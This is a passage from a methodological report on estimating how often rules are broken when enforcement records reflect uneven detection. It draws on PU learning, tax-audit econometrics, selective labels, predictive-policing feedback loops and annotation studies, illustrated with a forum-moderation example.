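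Errors in the assumed catch rate carry over to the estimated number of violations, and guessing too low distorts the estimate more than guessing too high. If the analyst assumed that moderators caught 5% of violations at night instead of the true 10%, the 50 removals would give an estimate of 1,000 violations, 500 too many. Assuming 20% would give 250, which is 250 too few. Chance also affects the estimate more when the catch rate is low, since one extra removal at night adds ten violations.

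Usually nobody knows the catch rates. Bekker and colleagues show that an analyst can still learn them together with the norm if c depends on fewer features of a case than v does. Suppose c depends only on whether it is day or night, while v may depend on anything. If the analyst splits the data into day and night, the catch rate is constant within each part, so Elkan and Noto's method works there. Each part still needs its own anchor set or something equivalent. When there are too many combinations of features for this, Bekker and colleagues use an algorithm that alternates between estimating how likely each unlabeled case is to be positive and refitting the models of v and c to those estimates, until the results stop changing.

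The choice of features for c matters a great deal. Weng and Engelhard simulated 4,000 patients with four features. Two determined whether a patient had a condition, and the other two determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. Half the patients had the condition, and half of those had no diagnosis when the study ended. When the model of diagnosis used only the two features that affected diagnosis, the method of Bekker and colleagues did nearly as well as a model trained on the patients' true status. When both parts of the model could use all four features, the method failed completely. Methods that assumed a constant catch rate did substantially worse than the version with the restricted diagnosis model.

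So the analyst has to know what affects detection, and may not notice a mistake. If moderators also caught blog links less often than advertisements because links take longer to read, correcting for the time of day would no longer be enough. The analyst would calculate too low a v for blog links, even though the model fit the record perfectly. A second anchor set that resembles the doubtful acts would help, such as links to blogs whose owners moderators have already told to stop.

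Weng and Engelhard also tested models that use the time until diagnosis. These work when doctors eventually diagnose nearly everyone with the condition, so that people still undiagnosed after long enough are mostly healthy. They suit a forum poorly. Moderators would probably stop removing comments from a thread within days because nobody reads it any more, and the remaining violations would look like permitted comments.

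### Modelling violation and detection together

Economists studying tax evasion faced the same problem and inferred the answer from differences between inspectors. Feinstein (1990) named the approach in *Detection Controlled Estimation*. Feinstein (1991), in *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection*, applied it to American tax returns for 1982 and 1985 that examiners had audited in a special programme of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

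The model has two equations. The first predicts how much income a taxpayer hid, from characteristics such as income, tax rate, age and whether the person owned a business. The second predicts what fraction of the hidden income the examiner found, from the examiner's civil-service grade and the complexity of the return. For the 43 examiners each year who had audited at least 15 returns in the sample, the second equation also uses the examiner's identity.

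In a simplified version, where an examiner finds either everything or nothing, an audit has two possible results:

- The examiner finds evasion, with probability vc.
- The examiner finds nothing, with probability (1 − v) + v(1 − c), which equals 1 − vc.

A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the observed audits most probable. Only the product vc appears in either line, so the two equations must contain different variables to separate v from c. For example, an examiner's identity should affect what the audit finds but not what the taxpayer did months earlier. If two examiners audit similar returns and one finds twice as much, the difference must come from detection.

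The forum's equivalent is the time of day, provided that users promote their blogs as often by day as by night. Moderators removed 5% of blog links by day and 1% by night, so the daytime catch rate must be five times the night-time rate. This comparison doesn't use the advertisements. The number of unread reports in the moderators' queue could serve the same purpose, unless the queue is long because of a wave of promotion, which would change v as well as c and invalidate the comparison.

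But a factor that affects only detection reveals the ratio of the catch rates and not their level:

| Share of blog links that are violations | Catch rate by day | Catch rate by night |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |

All three rows produce the same removals. Feinstein acknowledges this difficulty and gives an example of a model in which the average levels of evasion and detection cannot be separated. Other mathematical forms do separate them, but the estimated levels then depend partly on the shape of the curve the researcher chose. In effect, the model measures examiners against those who find the most evasion. The estimated detection rate of these top examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the model. Feinstein suggests establishing the level by giving some outstanding examiners a set of reference cases, which would serve the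 same purpose as the advertisements on the forum.

The average examiner found about half of the hidden income. For 1982, Feinstein estimated that total evasion was 1.94 times what the audits had detected, with a 90% interval from about 1.6 to 2.4. This put evasion by people who filed returns at $47.0 billion. The IRS had estimated $46.2 billion by a different method, which makes both figures more credible. Its estimate was based largely on a study in which a second group of examiners rechecked returns with information that the first group lacked.

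People at the IRS generally believed that false deductions were easier to detect than hidden income, because deductions leave a paper trail. But when Feinstein modelled the two separately, the estimated detection rate was somewhat lower for deductions. Either the belief was wrong or the model's absolute rates were, and Feinstein took the conflict as a reason to trust comparisons between examiners more than absolute rates. The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion where there was none, an assumption Feinstein attributes to IRS "folklore".

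### Using a range instead of a number

An analyst who can't defend any single catch rate may still be able to defend a range. If moderators catch between 10% and 50% of promotional blog links, a removal rate of 3% means that the share of violations is at least 3%/50% = 6% and at most 3%/10% = 30%. In general:

s(x)/c_max ≤ v(x) ≤ s(x)/c_min

That range is wide, but sometimes narrow enough to make a decision. A moderator who wants to know whether most blog links are violations can answer no, because at most 30% are. Ranges can also show which of two kinds of comment is more likely to be a violation. If moderators remove 20% of comments that contain a phone number and the same limits apply, at least 40% of those comments are violations, so they are more likely to be violations than blog links are, wherever the two catch rates lie within the limits. This works whenever the ratio of the higher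 sanction rate to the lower one is greater than c_max/c_min, which is five here. If moderators removed only 9% of comments with phone numbers, the ranges would overlap and the order would be uncertain.

It is easy to add false sanctions to this calculation, while most of the methods above leave them out. Solving the full equation for v gives

v(x) = (s(x) − f(x))/(c(x) − f(x))

If moderators wrongly remove up to 1% of permitted blog links, the lower limit falls from 6% to (3 − 1)/(50 − 1), or about 4%. The upper limit stays at 30%, since there may be no false sanctions. But if f could be as high as 3%, the lower limit would be zero, because every removal might have been a mistake. For rarely sanctioned acts, a small uncertainty about f can therefore matter more than a large uncertainty about c. Similarly, in PU learning, *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*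 extends its corrections of accuracy measures to data in which some labeled positives are really negative.

An analyst needs a basis for the limits placed on the catch rate, and one who wants a tidy answer will be tempted to make them too narrow. If moderators removed 60% of some kind of comment, and few of those removals were mistakes, their catch rate for it must be above 50%, so the data would show that an upper limit of 50% was too low. But nothing in the record would reveal that the true catch rate was below a lower limit of 10%.

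### When enforcers examine only some cases

Records often leave out the cases that an enforcer looked at and let go. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test both ill and healthy patients but store only the positive results. If the record also includes the negative results, we know the truth about every case that somebody examined, but nothing about the rest.

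This is the selective labels problem, best known from bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and we learn whether the defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve. A model that performs well on released defendants may do badly on the kind of people judges detain.

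Differences in leniency among decision-makers can help correct for missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), among others, with using these differences. If cases are assigned at random, a strict judge and a lenient judge face similar defendants, and the lenient judge's releases show how some of the people the strict judge detained would have behaved if released.

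Suppose a forum assigns 1,000 user reports at random to each of two moderators. Ana reads 800 of hers and finds 100 violations, while Ben reads only 200 and finds 60. Judging from Ben's results alone, his pile could contain anywhere from 60 violations, if the unread reports contain none, to 860, if they are all violations. Ana's pile must contain between 100 and 300. Because the reports were assigned at random, Ana's narrower range should roughly hold for Ben's pile too, so he missed somewhere between 40 and 240 violations.

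We can learn more if Ana would read every report that Ben would read. In that case, her 600 additional reports contained 40 additional violations, or about 7%, compared with 30% among the reports that Ben chose. This gives some idea of how common violations are among the reports that Ben only just decides to skip.

These calculations rely on several conditions:

1. Assignment must be random, or as good as random. If Ana handles the political threads, her pile isn't comparable with Ben's. An analyst can check this by comparing the topics, authors and dates of their reports.

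2. The enforcers must differ in how many cases they examine. This is easy to see in the data.

3. Assignment must affect the outcome only through the decision being studied, as *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to these methods, explains. If strict judges also impose tougher conditions on the people they release, their defendants may behave differently for that reason.

4. For the last step, the stricter enforcer must act in every case where the more lenient one would. Economists call this monotonicity. It fails if Ben reads Russian and picks out Russian comments that Ana skips. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) considers a weaker version, under which this ordering has to hold only among judges who share observed characteristics.

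To measure judges' leniency, *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (2017) calculates each judge's severity separately by region and type of crime, leaving out the defendant's own case. If that case were included, a judge with only ten cases would be measured as stricter for each detained defendant, because that defendant's detention would be one of the ten decisions counted.

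The biggest limitation for inferring norms is that the two moderators must mean the same thing by a violation. Whether a defendant returned to court is a fact that doesn't depend on the judge, but moderators can disagree about what counts as a violation. If Ana finds more violations than Ben, she may have read more, or she may count a sarcastic reply as an insult when Ben does not. Random assignment makes their piles similar but doesn't show whose standard is right. Having both of them judge the same hundred comments would show how much of the difference comes from their standards. Many forums also let moderators choose which reports to open, in which case even the first condition fails.

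### When more information makes the predictions worse

Analysts often train a model on every available feature and rely on the fitting process to select the useful ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make predictions worse when the outcome in the data is a proxy for the outcome of interest. For example, adding a feature can improve predictions of arrests while worsening predictions of crime.

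Consider two people with five arrests each. One lives where police catch half of all offences, and so has committed about ten. The other lives where police catch a tenth, and has committed about 50. Suppose the average person with a record commits 20 offences a year in either place, and everyone's behaviour moves halfway towards that average by the following year. Here is what we should expect:

| | Past arrests | Past offences | Next year's offences | Next year's arrests |
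|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed area | 5 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Lightly policed area | 5 | 50 | 35 | 3.5 |

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. A model that predicts arrests will correctly predict more future arrests for that person. Anyone who interprets its output as a forecast of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that used only past arrests would give both the same score, which is also wrong, but less so.

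Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Leaving out the extra feature reduces the average squared error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other features, that feature is associated with a higher value of the proxy and a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. They prove this for models in which the extra feature has a linear effect. The result also holds when the feature is unrelated to the true outcome.

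The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Their theorem implies that in the linear case, when the feature goes with more arrests, it is better to omit it whenever

Cov(behaviour, feature) < ½ Cov(arrests, feature)

where both covariances are averages among people who are alike on the other features. A neighbourhood could therefore be a genuine sign of slightly more crime and still make the predictions worse, because the model would exaggerate its importance.

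In the paper's simulation, each person has a level of criminal behaviour and of arrests in two periods, and lives in an area with more or less policing. A parameter β sets how strongly area is related to behaviour, with 1 being a perfect correlation. With the other parameters at the paper's values, the signs are opposite only up to a β of about 0.09, but the formula above implies that the model without neighbourhood remains better until about 0.38.

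The usual advice to use more information is right if the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features. It can fail when the errors depend on the features, as they do under selective enforcement.

The two empirical tests deserve different weight. In one, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019 to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, with or without an indicator for a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about the district. The model without the indicator was better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and the model with it was better when they were sufficiently more likely to. The test shows that whether to include the indicator depends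 on how reoffending differs between districts, but since that difference is unknown, it doesn't show which model is better in that county.

The other test had real data on both outcomes, though they were released as a synthetic copy to protect patients' privacy. Hospitals had been using predicted medical costs to choose patients for a programme meant for those with the greatest medical need. At every programme size, a model with 150 features, including past costs and demographics, selected fewer patients with at least three chronic diseases than a model that used only the 128 features describing current health. The simpler model also selected more Black patients, whose costs had been lower than those of equally sick white patients.

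All this is compatible with the advice to add the city to a description of assaults, or the author's karma to a description of removed posts, as long as the analyst uses these features to correct for uneven detection and not to judge how bad the act was. Comparing two kinds of assault within Memphis removes the effect of the city's low arrest rate. Using residence in Memphis to judge how bad an assault was would put that effect back in. In the formula, a feature that affects only detection belongs in the model of c and should stay out of v.

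Leaving a feature out may not remove its influence, as with race in the traffic-stop data. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, added errors to the training labels of disadvantaged groups in seven data sets and tested the resulting models on unaltered labels. The combination of biased labels and features that revealed group membership could do far more damage than having too few examples of the group.

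### Modelling the bias

Dropping the neighbourhood discards information. The person with five arrests in a lightly policed area probably is the more active offender, and a model could infer that if it accounted for how policing affects arrests. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) build such models in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. One layer describes behaviour, which nobody observes, and another describes how behaviour and policing together produce arrests. The researchers express their existing beliefs about each unknown number as a probability distribution, called a prior, which they then update with the data.

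Mikhaeil and colleagues tested their model on the simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. It predicted behaviour better than the regressions with and without neighbourhood, and almost as well as a regression trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were also unrelated to neighbourhood, unlike those of both regressions. However, they had centred their priors for β and the effect of behaviour on arrests at the true values, which they knew because the data were simulated. When they used wrong values, the predictions became less accurate, and a wrong β made the errors vary with neighbourhood again. They concede that hardly anyone could know β for crime in real life.

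Their second example is more encouraging because the necessary knowledge exists. An American health survey asks people whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. Other research had estimated that 29% of uninsured diabetics and 16% of insured diabetics were undiagnosed, which in this report's terms means catch rates of 71% and 84%. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and including insurance status made the predictions worse. The Bayesian model used the published rates to correct for missed diagnoses, and its predictions came close to those of a model trained on actual disease.

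A prior is like the range of catch rates for blog links, but it also specifies which values are most plausible. More data will not correct a bad prior about something the data can't identify. An analyst who firmly believes the catch rate is 30% will conclude that 10% of blog links are violations, whether there are 10,000 links or 10 million. Mikhaeil and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the model with different values and reporting how much the predictions change.

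Biased labels also complicate the argument that making risk models fairer reduces public safety. That argument draws on research that often finds models become less accurate when they are forced to treat racial groups more equally. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that accuracy is usually measured by how well a model predicts rearrest, which is itself biased. They studied data behind COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. They report that common models made the racial bias in the data worse, and that constraints to reduce it did not lower "the type of accuracy that matters".

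Their criticism of the measure is sound. Suppose two groups of users each promote their own blogs in 10% of their links, but moderators catch 50% of one group's violations and 10% of the other's. Requiring a model to give both groups the same score will make it predict removals less accurately but violations more accurately. The fairer model appears to lose accuracy only because it no longer reproduces the moderators' bias.

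But the same removals could occur if moderators treated both groups alike and one group broke the rule five times as often. The constraint would then make the model worse at predicting both removals and violations. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. So a fairness constraint that makes a model less accurate at predicting rearrest may or may not make it less accurate at predicting crime, even if we know the arrest data are biased. We also can't assume the direction of the bias, since the racial disparities in speeding citations and robbery arrests ran in opposite directions.

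### Comparing the methods

The choice of method depends mostly on what the analyst knows besides the sanctions. If one kind of act is certainly prohibited, the analyst can use it to estimate a catch rate, and can check that estimate against a second such kind. If the enforcers are named, the analyst can compare them. Without either kind of information, the analyst can estimate only a range. The signs of failure below are worth looking for, but a method can fail without showing any of them, as the example of three different forums with identical removals shows.

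| Method | Data needed besides sanctions | Main assumption | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant catch rate (Elkan and Noto) | All acts, sanctioned or not, and an anchor set | Enforcers catch every kind of violation at the same rate | Violation rates above 100%, or different sanction rates for two kinds of certain violation |
| Varying catch rate (Bekker and colleagues) | The same, plus the features that affect detection | Detection depends on those features and no others | Certain violations that share those features have different sanction rates |
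| Detection controlled estimation (Feinstein) | Who handled each case, or another factor that affects only detection | The factor has no connection with how often people break the norm | Implausible detection rates, or results that change with the mathematical form |
| Range of catch rates | Defensible upper and lower limits | The true rate lies between them | A sanction rate above the upper limit that false sanctions can't explain |
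| Differences in leniency | Results of all examined cases, and who examined them | Random assignment and a shared standard | Enforcers have different mixes of cases, or the one who examines more finds fewer violations |
| Leaving out a feature (Zanger-Tishler and colleagues) | A small sample with true outcomes, or good reasons to expect a weak link | The feature says much less about conduct than about enforcement | The model with the feature does better on the sample |
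| Bayesian measurement model (Mikhaeil and colleagues) | Outside estimates of how violations become sanctions | Those estimates and the model's structure are roughly right | Predictions change greatly under other plausible priors, or data simulated from the model look unlike the record |

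## Gathering evidence that enforcers did not select

Collecting more sanctions from the same enforcers can't give an analyst the outside facts needed to correct a record. If the enforcers now use a model trained on the old sanctions to decide where to look, the new sanctions will tend to match the model's predictions even when those predictions are wrong.

Suppose a forum gets equal numbers of comments about politics and sport, and 10% of each break the rules. Moderators have time to read 1,000 comments a day. So far they have removed 60 political comments and 40 sports comments, so a model selects 600 political comments and 400 sports comments for them to read. They find 60 political violations and 40 sports violations, add these to the data and retrain the model. After 100 days the data contain 6,060 political removals and 4,040 sports removals. The analyst now has about a hundred times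 as much data but still estimates that politics accounts for 60% of violations, when the true share is 50%.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Police departments that use software to choose where to patrol run the same risk. One of the first such programs, PredPol, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and predicts the next day's crime in each from the type, place and time of past crimes.

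Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

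Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In this first run, patrols had no effect on the data. In a second run, the researchers added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed these extra crimes into the next day's predictions. Those predictions increasingly placed most crime in the squares the algorithm had already chosen.

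The 20% is an assumption, so the second run shows how a loop could work but not how strong it is in practice. Critics also objected that people don't always use drugs where they live, and that PredPol does not predict drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often at home. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because the health survey offered an independent comparison. More importantly, the loop doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use, because even data that started out representative would stop being so once police began finding extra crime in the squares the algorithm selected.

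### Why the loop doesn't correct itself

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds one red ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood A and one black ball for each crime recorded in neighbourhood B. Each day goes like this:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the only police officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
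2. Put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, not necessarily at half. The starting balls determine which values are likely. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100% red. One that starts with 60 red and 40 black will probably end up between 50% and 70% red.

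If the crime rates differ even slightly, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, but this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 11% in A and 10% in B. By the time B's black balls have grown by a factor of 100, we would expect A's red balls to have grown by a factor of about 100^1.1, or 158. Starting from ten of each, that gives 1,000 black and about 1,585 red, so A gets 61% of patrols when it should get 52%. For A to get 90%, B would need roughly 35 billion recorded crimes. The process is much faster when the crime rates are further apart or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol.

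Using Lum and Isaac's data, Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, one with the most recorded drug incidents (609) and one with only seven. Based on estimated drug use, the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. In their urn model, with old balls gradually disappearing, all patrols eventually went to the first area.

Most departments also use crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers are. When reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 66% of patrols. That is much closer to 61%, but the calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the same rate. The Bogotá study shows the effect of unequal reporting rates.

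The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes, dropping a larger share from neighbourhoods the police were more likely to visit. On the forum, political comments got 60% of the moderators' attention, so the analyst drops 60% of the 60 political removals and keeps 24. Sports comments got 40%, so the analyst drops 40% of the 40 sports removals and also keeps 24. The two topics now look equally bad, as they should. If the forum has counted how many comments moderators read on each topic, the analyst can get the same answer without discarding anything by dividing removals by comments read.

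With this correction, both the urn and PredPol's own algorithm fluctuated around the correct shares in simulations, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction needs at least some patrols in every neighbourhood, because it can't reweight crimes that nobody discovered. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it might not work otherwise. If violations were equally common in sports and political comments, but moderators recognised all of those in sports and only half of those in politics, the corrected data would show twice as much rule-breaking in sports.

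### What happened in practice

Later simulations suggest that the loop can also arise without sophisticated software. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated patrols in Baltimore also became more concentrated when they followed ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. Over 300 simulated days, PredPol was usually fairer and more accurate than the maps. The paper reports that PredPol's bias grew faster, although by one measure of racial bias a map based on the latest month's crimes changed fastest in five of the eight settings. In some settings the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, so a loop need not exaggerate the disparity that critics expect.

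Studies of real deployments have had mixed results. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares to patrol, drawn up by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and the officers did not know which had been used. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested was about the same with either map. Arrests were roughly twice as common inside the algorithm's squares as inside the analysts', but there was also more crime there. Arrests per crime in the algorithm's squares were about the same as in the analysts' in two divisions and lower in the third.

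This is good evidence that arrests were no more biased under the algorithm's maps than under the analysts' maps, though the analysts may have been biased too. The trial is weak evidence about a feedback loop that builds up over months, because the two kinds of map alternated at random. If one day's patrols distorted the crime data, they distorted the data available for both kinds of map afterwards. The trial also used reported burglaries and car thefts, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. The researchers were more pessimistic about systems that predict discretionary offences or arrests.

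A loop also requires officers to follow the predictions. The Markup (2021) obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in those areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction for that day. Officers may have ignored the predictions, or gone to the predicted locations and made no additional arrests. Almost no department released data that could show which happened.

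Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, separated the effect of patrols from the crime that attracted them. In November 2019 a large American police agency added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the squares that officers were sent to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones they were never shown. Telling officers to patrol a square reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 squares. The evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased was weaker.

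The direction of the feedback loop depends on the offence. When patrols deter burglary, they produce fewer burglary records, and the algorithm becomes less likely to select the square. When patrols mostly uncover offences that would otherwise go unseen, such as traffic violations, they produce more records, which lead to more patrols. Racial disparities in arrests grew in both cases, but for different reasons. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while arrests of Black people in traffic incidents seem to have risen.

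None of these three studies tracked patrols, records and new predictions together for several years, so nobody has shown runaway feedback like that in the urn model in a deployed system. Someone who trains a model on such records still can't tell from them how much of the pattern the software caused.

### Checking at random

Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer who went to a randomly chosen neighbourhood each day would learn the true crime rates, because past records would not influence where the officer looked next. Few police forces could justify always patrolling this way, but an enforcer can choose a small share of its checks at random and learn from those.

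The US Internal Revenue Service does this. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, describe its two kinds of audit:

| | Research audits | Operational audits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure how accurate tax returns are | Find and correct particular errors |
| Selection | Random, at known rates for different groups of taxpayers | Rules, risk scores or an examiner's choice |
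| Number | About 13,500 to 15,500 a year | 780,627 for tax year 2014 |
| Scope | Nearly every line of the return | Often a few items, by post |

Operational audits make up about 98% of the total, but they are a poor guide to how people behave because the IRS chose them based on suspicion and convenience. Their results also depend on staffing. Audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. That drop doesn't suggest that taxpayers became more honest or the law more lenient.

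Random selection stops enforcers from choosing which returns get examined, but examiners can still miss evasion in those returns. The IRS therefore adjusts the results with detection controlled estimation, the method that Feinstein used to compare examiners. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reports that this adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The increase is by a factor of 1.92, almost the same as Feinstein's 1.94 for 1982. Nearly half of the adjusted estimate is therefore for evasion that nobody found, even in the IRS's most thorough audits. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating what caused this gap.

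Forum moderators who read 1,000 random comments will still miss an insult that depends on a local joke. Having two people read each comment independently gives some idea of how much a single reader misses, though both may miss the same joke.

### What random audits revealed about race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and its main system for auditing low-income workers selects returns automatically. Elzayn and colleagues nevertheless estimate that Black taxpayers are 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited as other taxpayers, with about 1.2% to 1.7% audited each year, compared with about 0.4% of everyone else.

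The estimate is a range because the researchers had to infer race from names and neighbourhoods. They used two formulas, one that should understate the disparity and one that should overstate it. North Carolina voter records, in which many people had stated their race, supported this assumption.

Much of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low or middle incomes. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. The researchers could not tell from the operational audits alone whether Black claimants underreported more tax, because of the selective labels problem. They therefore used 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, Black claimants still had a higher audit rate.

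Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate different ways of selecting claimants. If the IRS picked the returns with the most underreported tax of any kind, it would audit Black claimants at a lower rate than others. If it picked returns that claimed too much in credits, the stated aim of its main programme, it would audit them at a higher rate. The people who underreported the most had hidden enough business income to appear eligible for the credit, and they were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often seemed to break the rules about which children a taxpayer can claim. The IRS checks those rules cheaply by post, while checking business income takes more work.

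The disparity therefore comes largely from a decision about which violations to pursue, though the simulations suggest that flaws in the prediction model add to it. Operational audits produce many penalties for wrongly claiming a child and few for hiding business income. A model that learned tax norms from these audits could easily rank the first offence as more serious, even though hidden business income accounted for the largest losses.

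### How many random checks are enough?

Random checks are an inefficient way to find rare violations. If 1% of comments break a rule, 1,000 random checks will find about 10 violations, and usually between 4 and 16. If moderators find 10, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Finding about 10 violations in 1,000 checks is enough to show that the rule is seldom broken, but not to learn much about how people break it. If the forum has 20 topics, that is an average of half a violation per topic. Halving the relative error requires four times as many checks, so 4,000 checks, which would find about 40 violations. If only one comment in 1,000 breaks a rule, 1,000 checks have a 37% chance of finding no violations. Finding none still shows that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

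Checking suspicious cases more often makes better use of moderators' time, as long as every case has some known chance of selection. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 comments, and there are 82 violations among the flagged comments and 18 among the other 9,000. If moderators read 500 random comments from each group, they should find about 41 violations in the flagged group and one in the other. Each of the 41 stands for two violations, and the one stands for 18, which gives the correct total of 100.

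The moderators now have 42 examples, whereas a simple random sample would have given them ten. But nearly all of the 42 are violations that the model already recognises. There is a 37% chance that they will find none of the violations it misses, which are the ones that would improve it. Reading more of the unflagged comments is tedious, but nothing else in the forum's data can substitute for it.

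Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The burden is negligible when a moderator silently reads a public comment, but a tax audit can freeze a poor family's refund for months, and the police can't search homes at random to gather data. Where random checks are too burdensome or not allowed, an analyst has to rely on other independent sources, such as victim surveys.

### Asking people whether a rule was broken

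A randomly chosen comment is useful only after somebody has decided whether it breaks the norm. One way to decide is to turn the rule into simple factual questions. If a forum bans obscene language, annotators can mark which comments contain obscene language, and a program can mark those comments as violations. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this method gives different answers from asking annotators directly whether a comment breaks the rule, although it looks more objective.

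They wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or large size in a dog. For each code they chose 2,000 photographs or pieces of text, and 20 people judged each one in each of two ways:

- In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present. They saw no rule, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if a person marked any of the features.
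- In the normative condition, people read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their answer.

The rules depended only on the features, so the two methods should have agreed, but the factual method produced more violations under all four codes. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two sets of answers differed significantly for 38% of the meals and 3.5% of the comments. Among meals on which people disagreed about the features, the answers differed significantly for 63%.

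Part of this could come from combining three questions. If people wrongly mark each feature 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, they will wrongly mark at least one of the three about 14% of the time. But people also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often in the factual condition, which combining questions can't explain. Someone in the normative condition who had already decided that a meal was acceptable might have seen no reason to mark it as sugary. The researchers tested this by changing the order of the questions for some participants and found no significant difference.

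They also considered whether people in the factual condition simply lacked context, since a neckline might seem more revealing to someone who knows the setting is an office. A third group answered the factual questions after learning the setting, and their answers still differed from the normative ones.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is a small error, but saying that its owner has broken the rules could harm someone, so people may want stronger evidence first. The experiment did not directly test this explanation, but it fits the finding that people often judged close cases acceptable.

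Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate than models trained on the normative labels at predicting people's verdicts on new items, and they wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. The extra false reports matter most when violations are rare. If 10 of 1,000 comments break a rule, a model that wrongly flags 2% of the permitted comments flags about 20 of them, and a model that wrongly flags 5% flags about 50.

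Normative labels are a better guide to an intended norm if the labelers understand that norm. Balagopalan and colleagues recruited paid workers online to apply invented codes, so there was no community standard for the workers to misunderstand. On a real forum, strangers might read friendly teasing as abuse. It is better to ask experienced members, show them the whole thread, and have several people judge each comment without knowing whether moderators removed it. Their disagreements are worth keeping, because a comment that half of them would remove is a borderline case, and a majority-vote label would hide that.

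### Asking the enforcers

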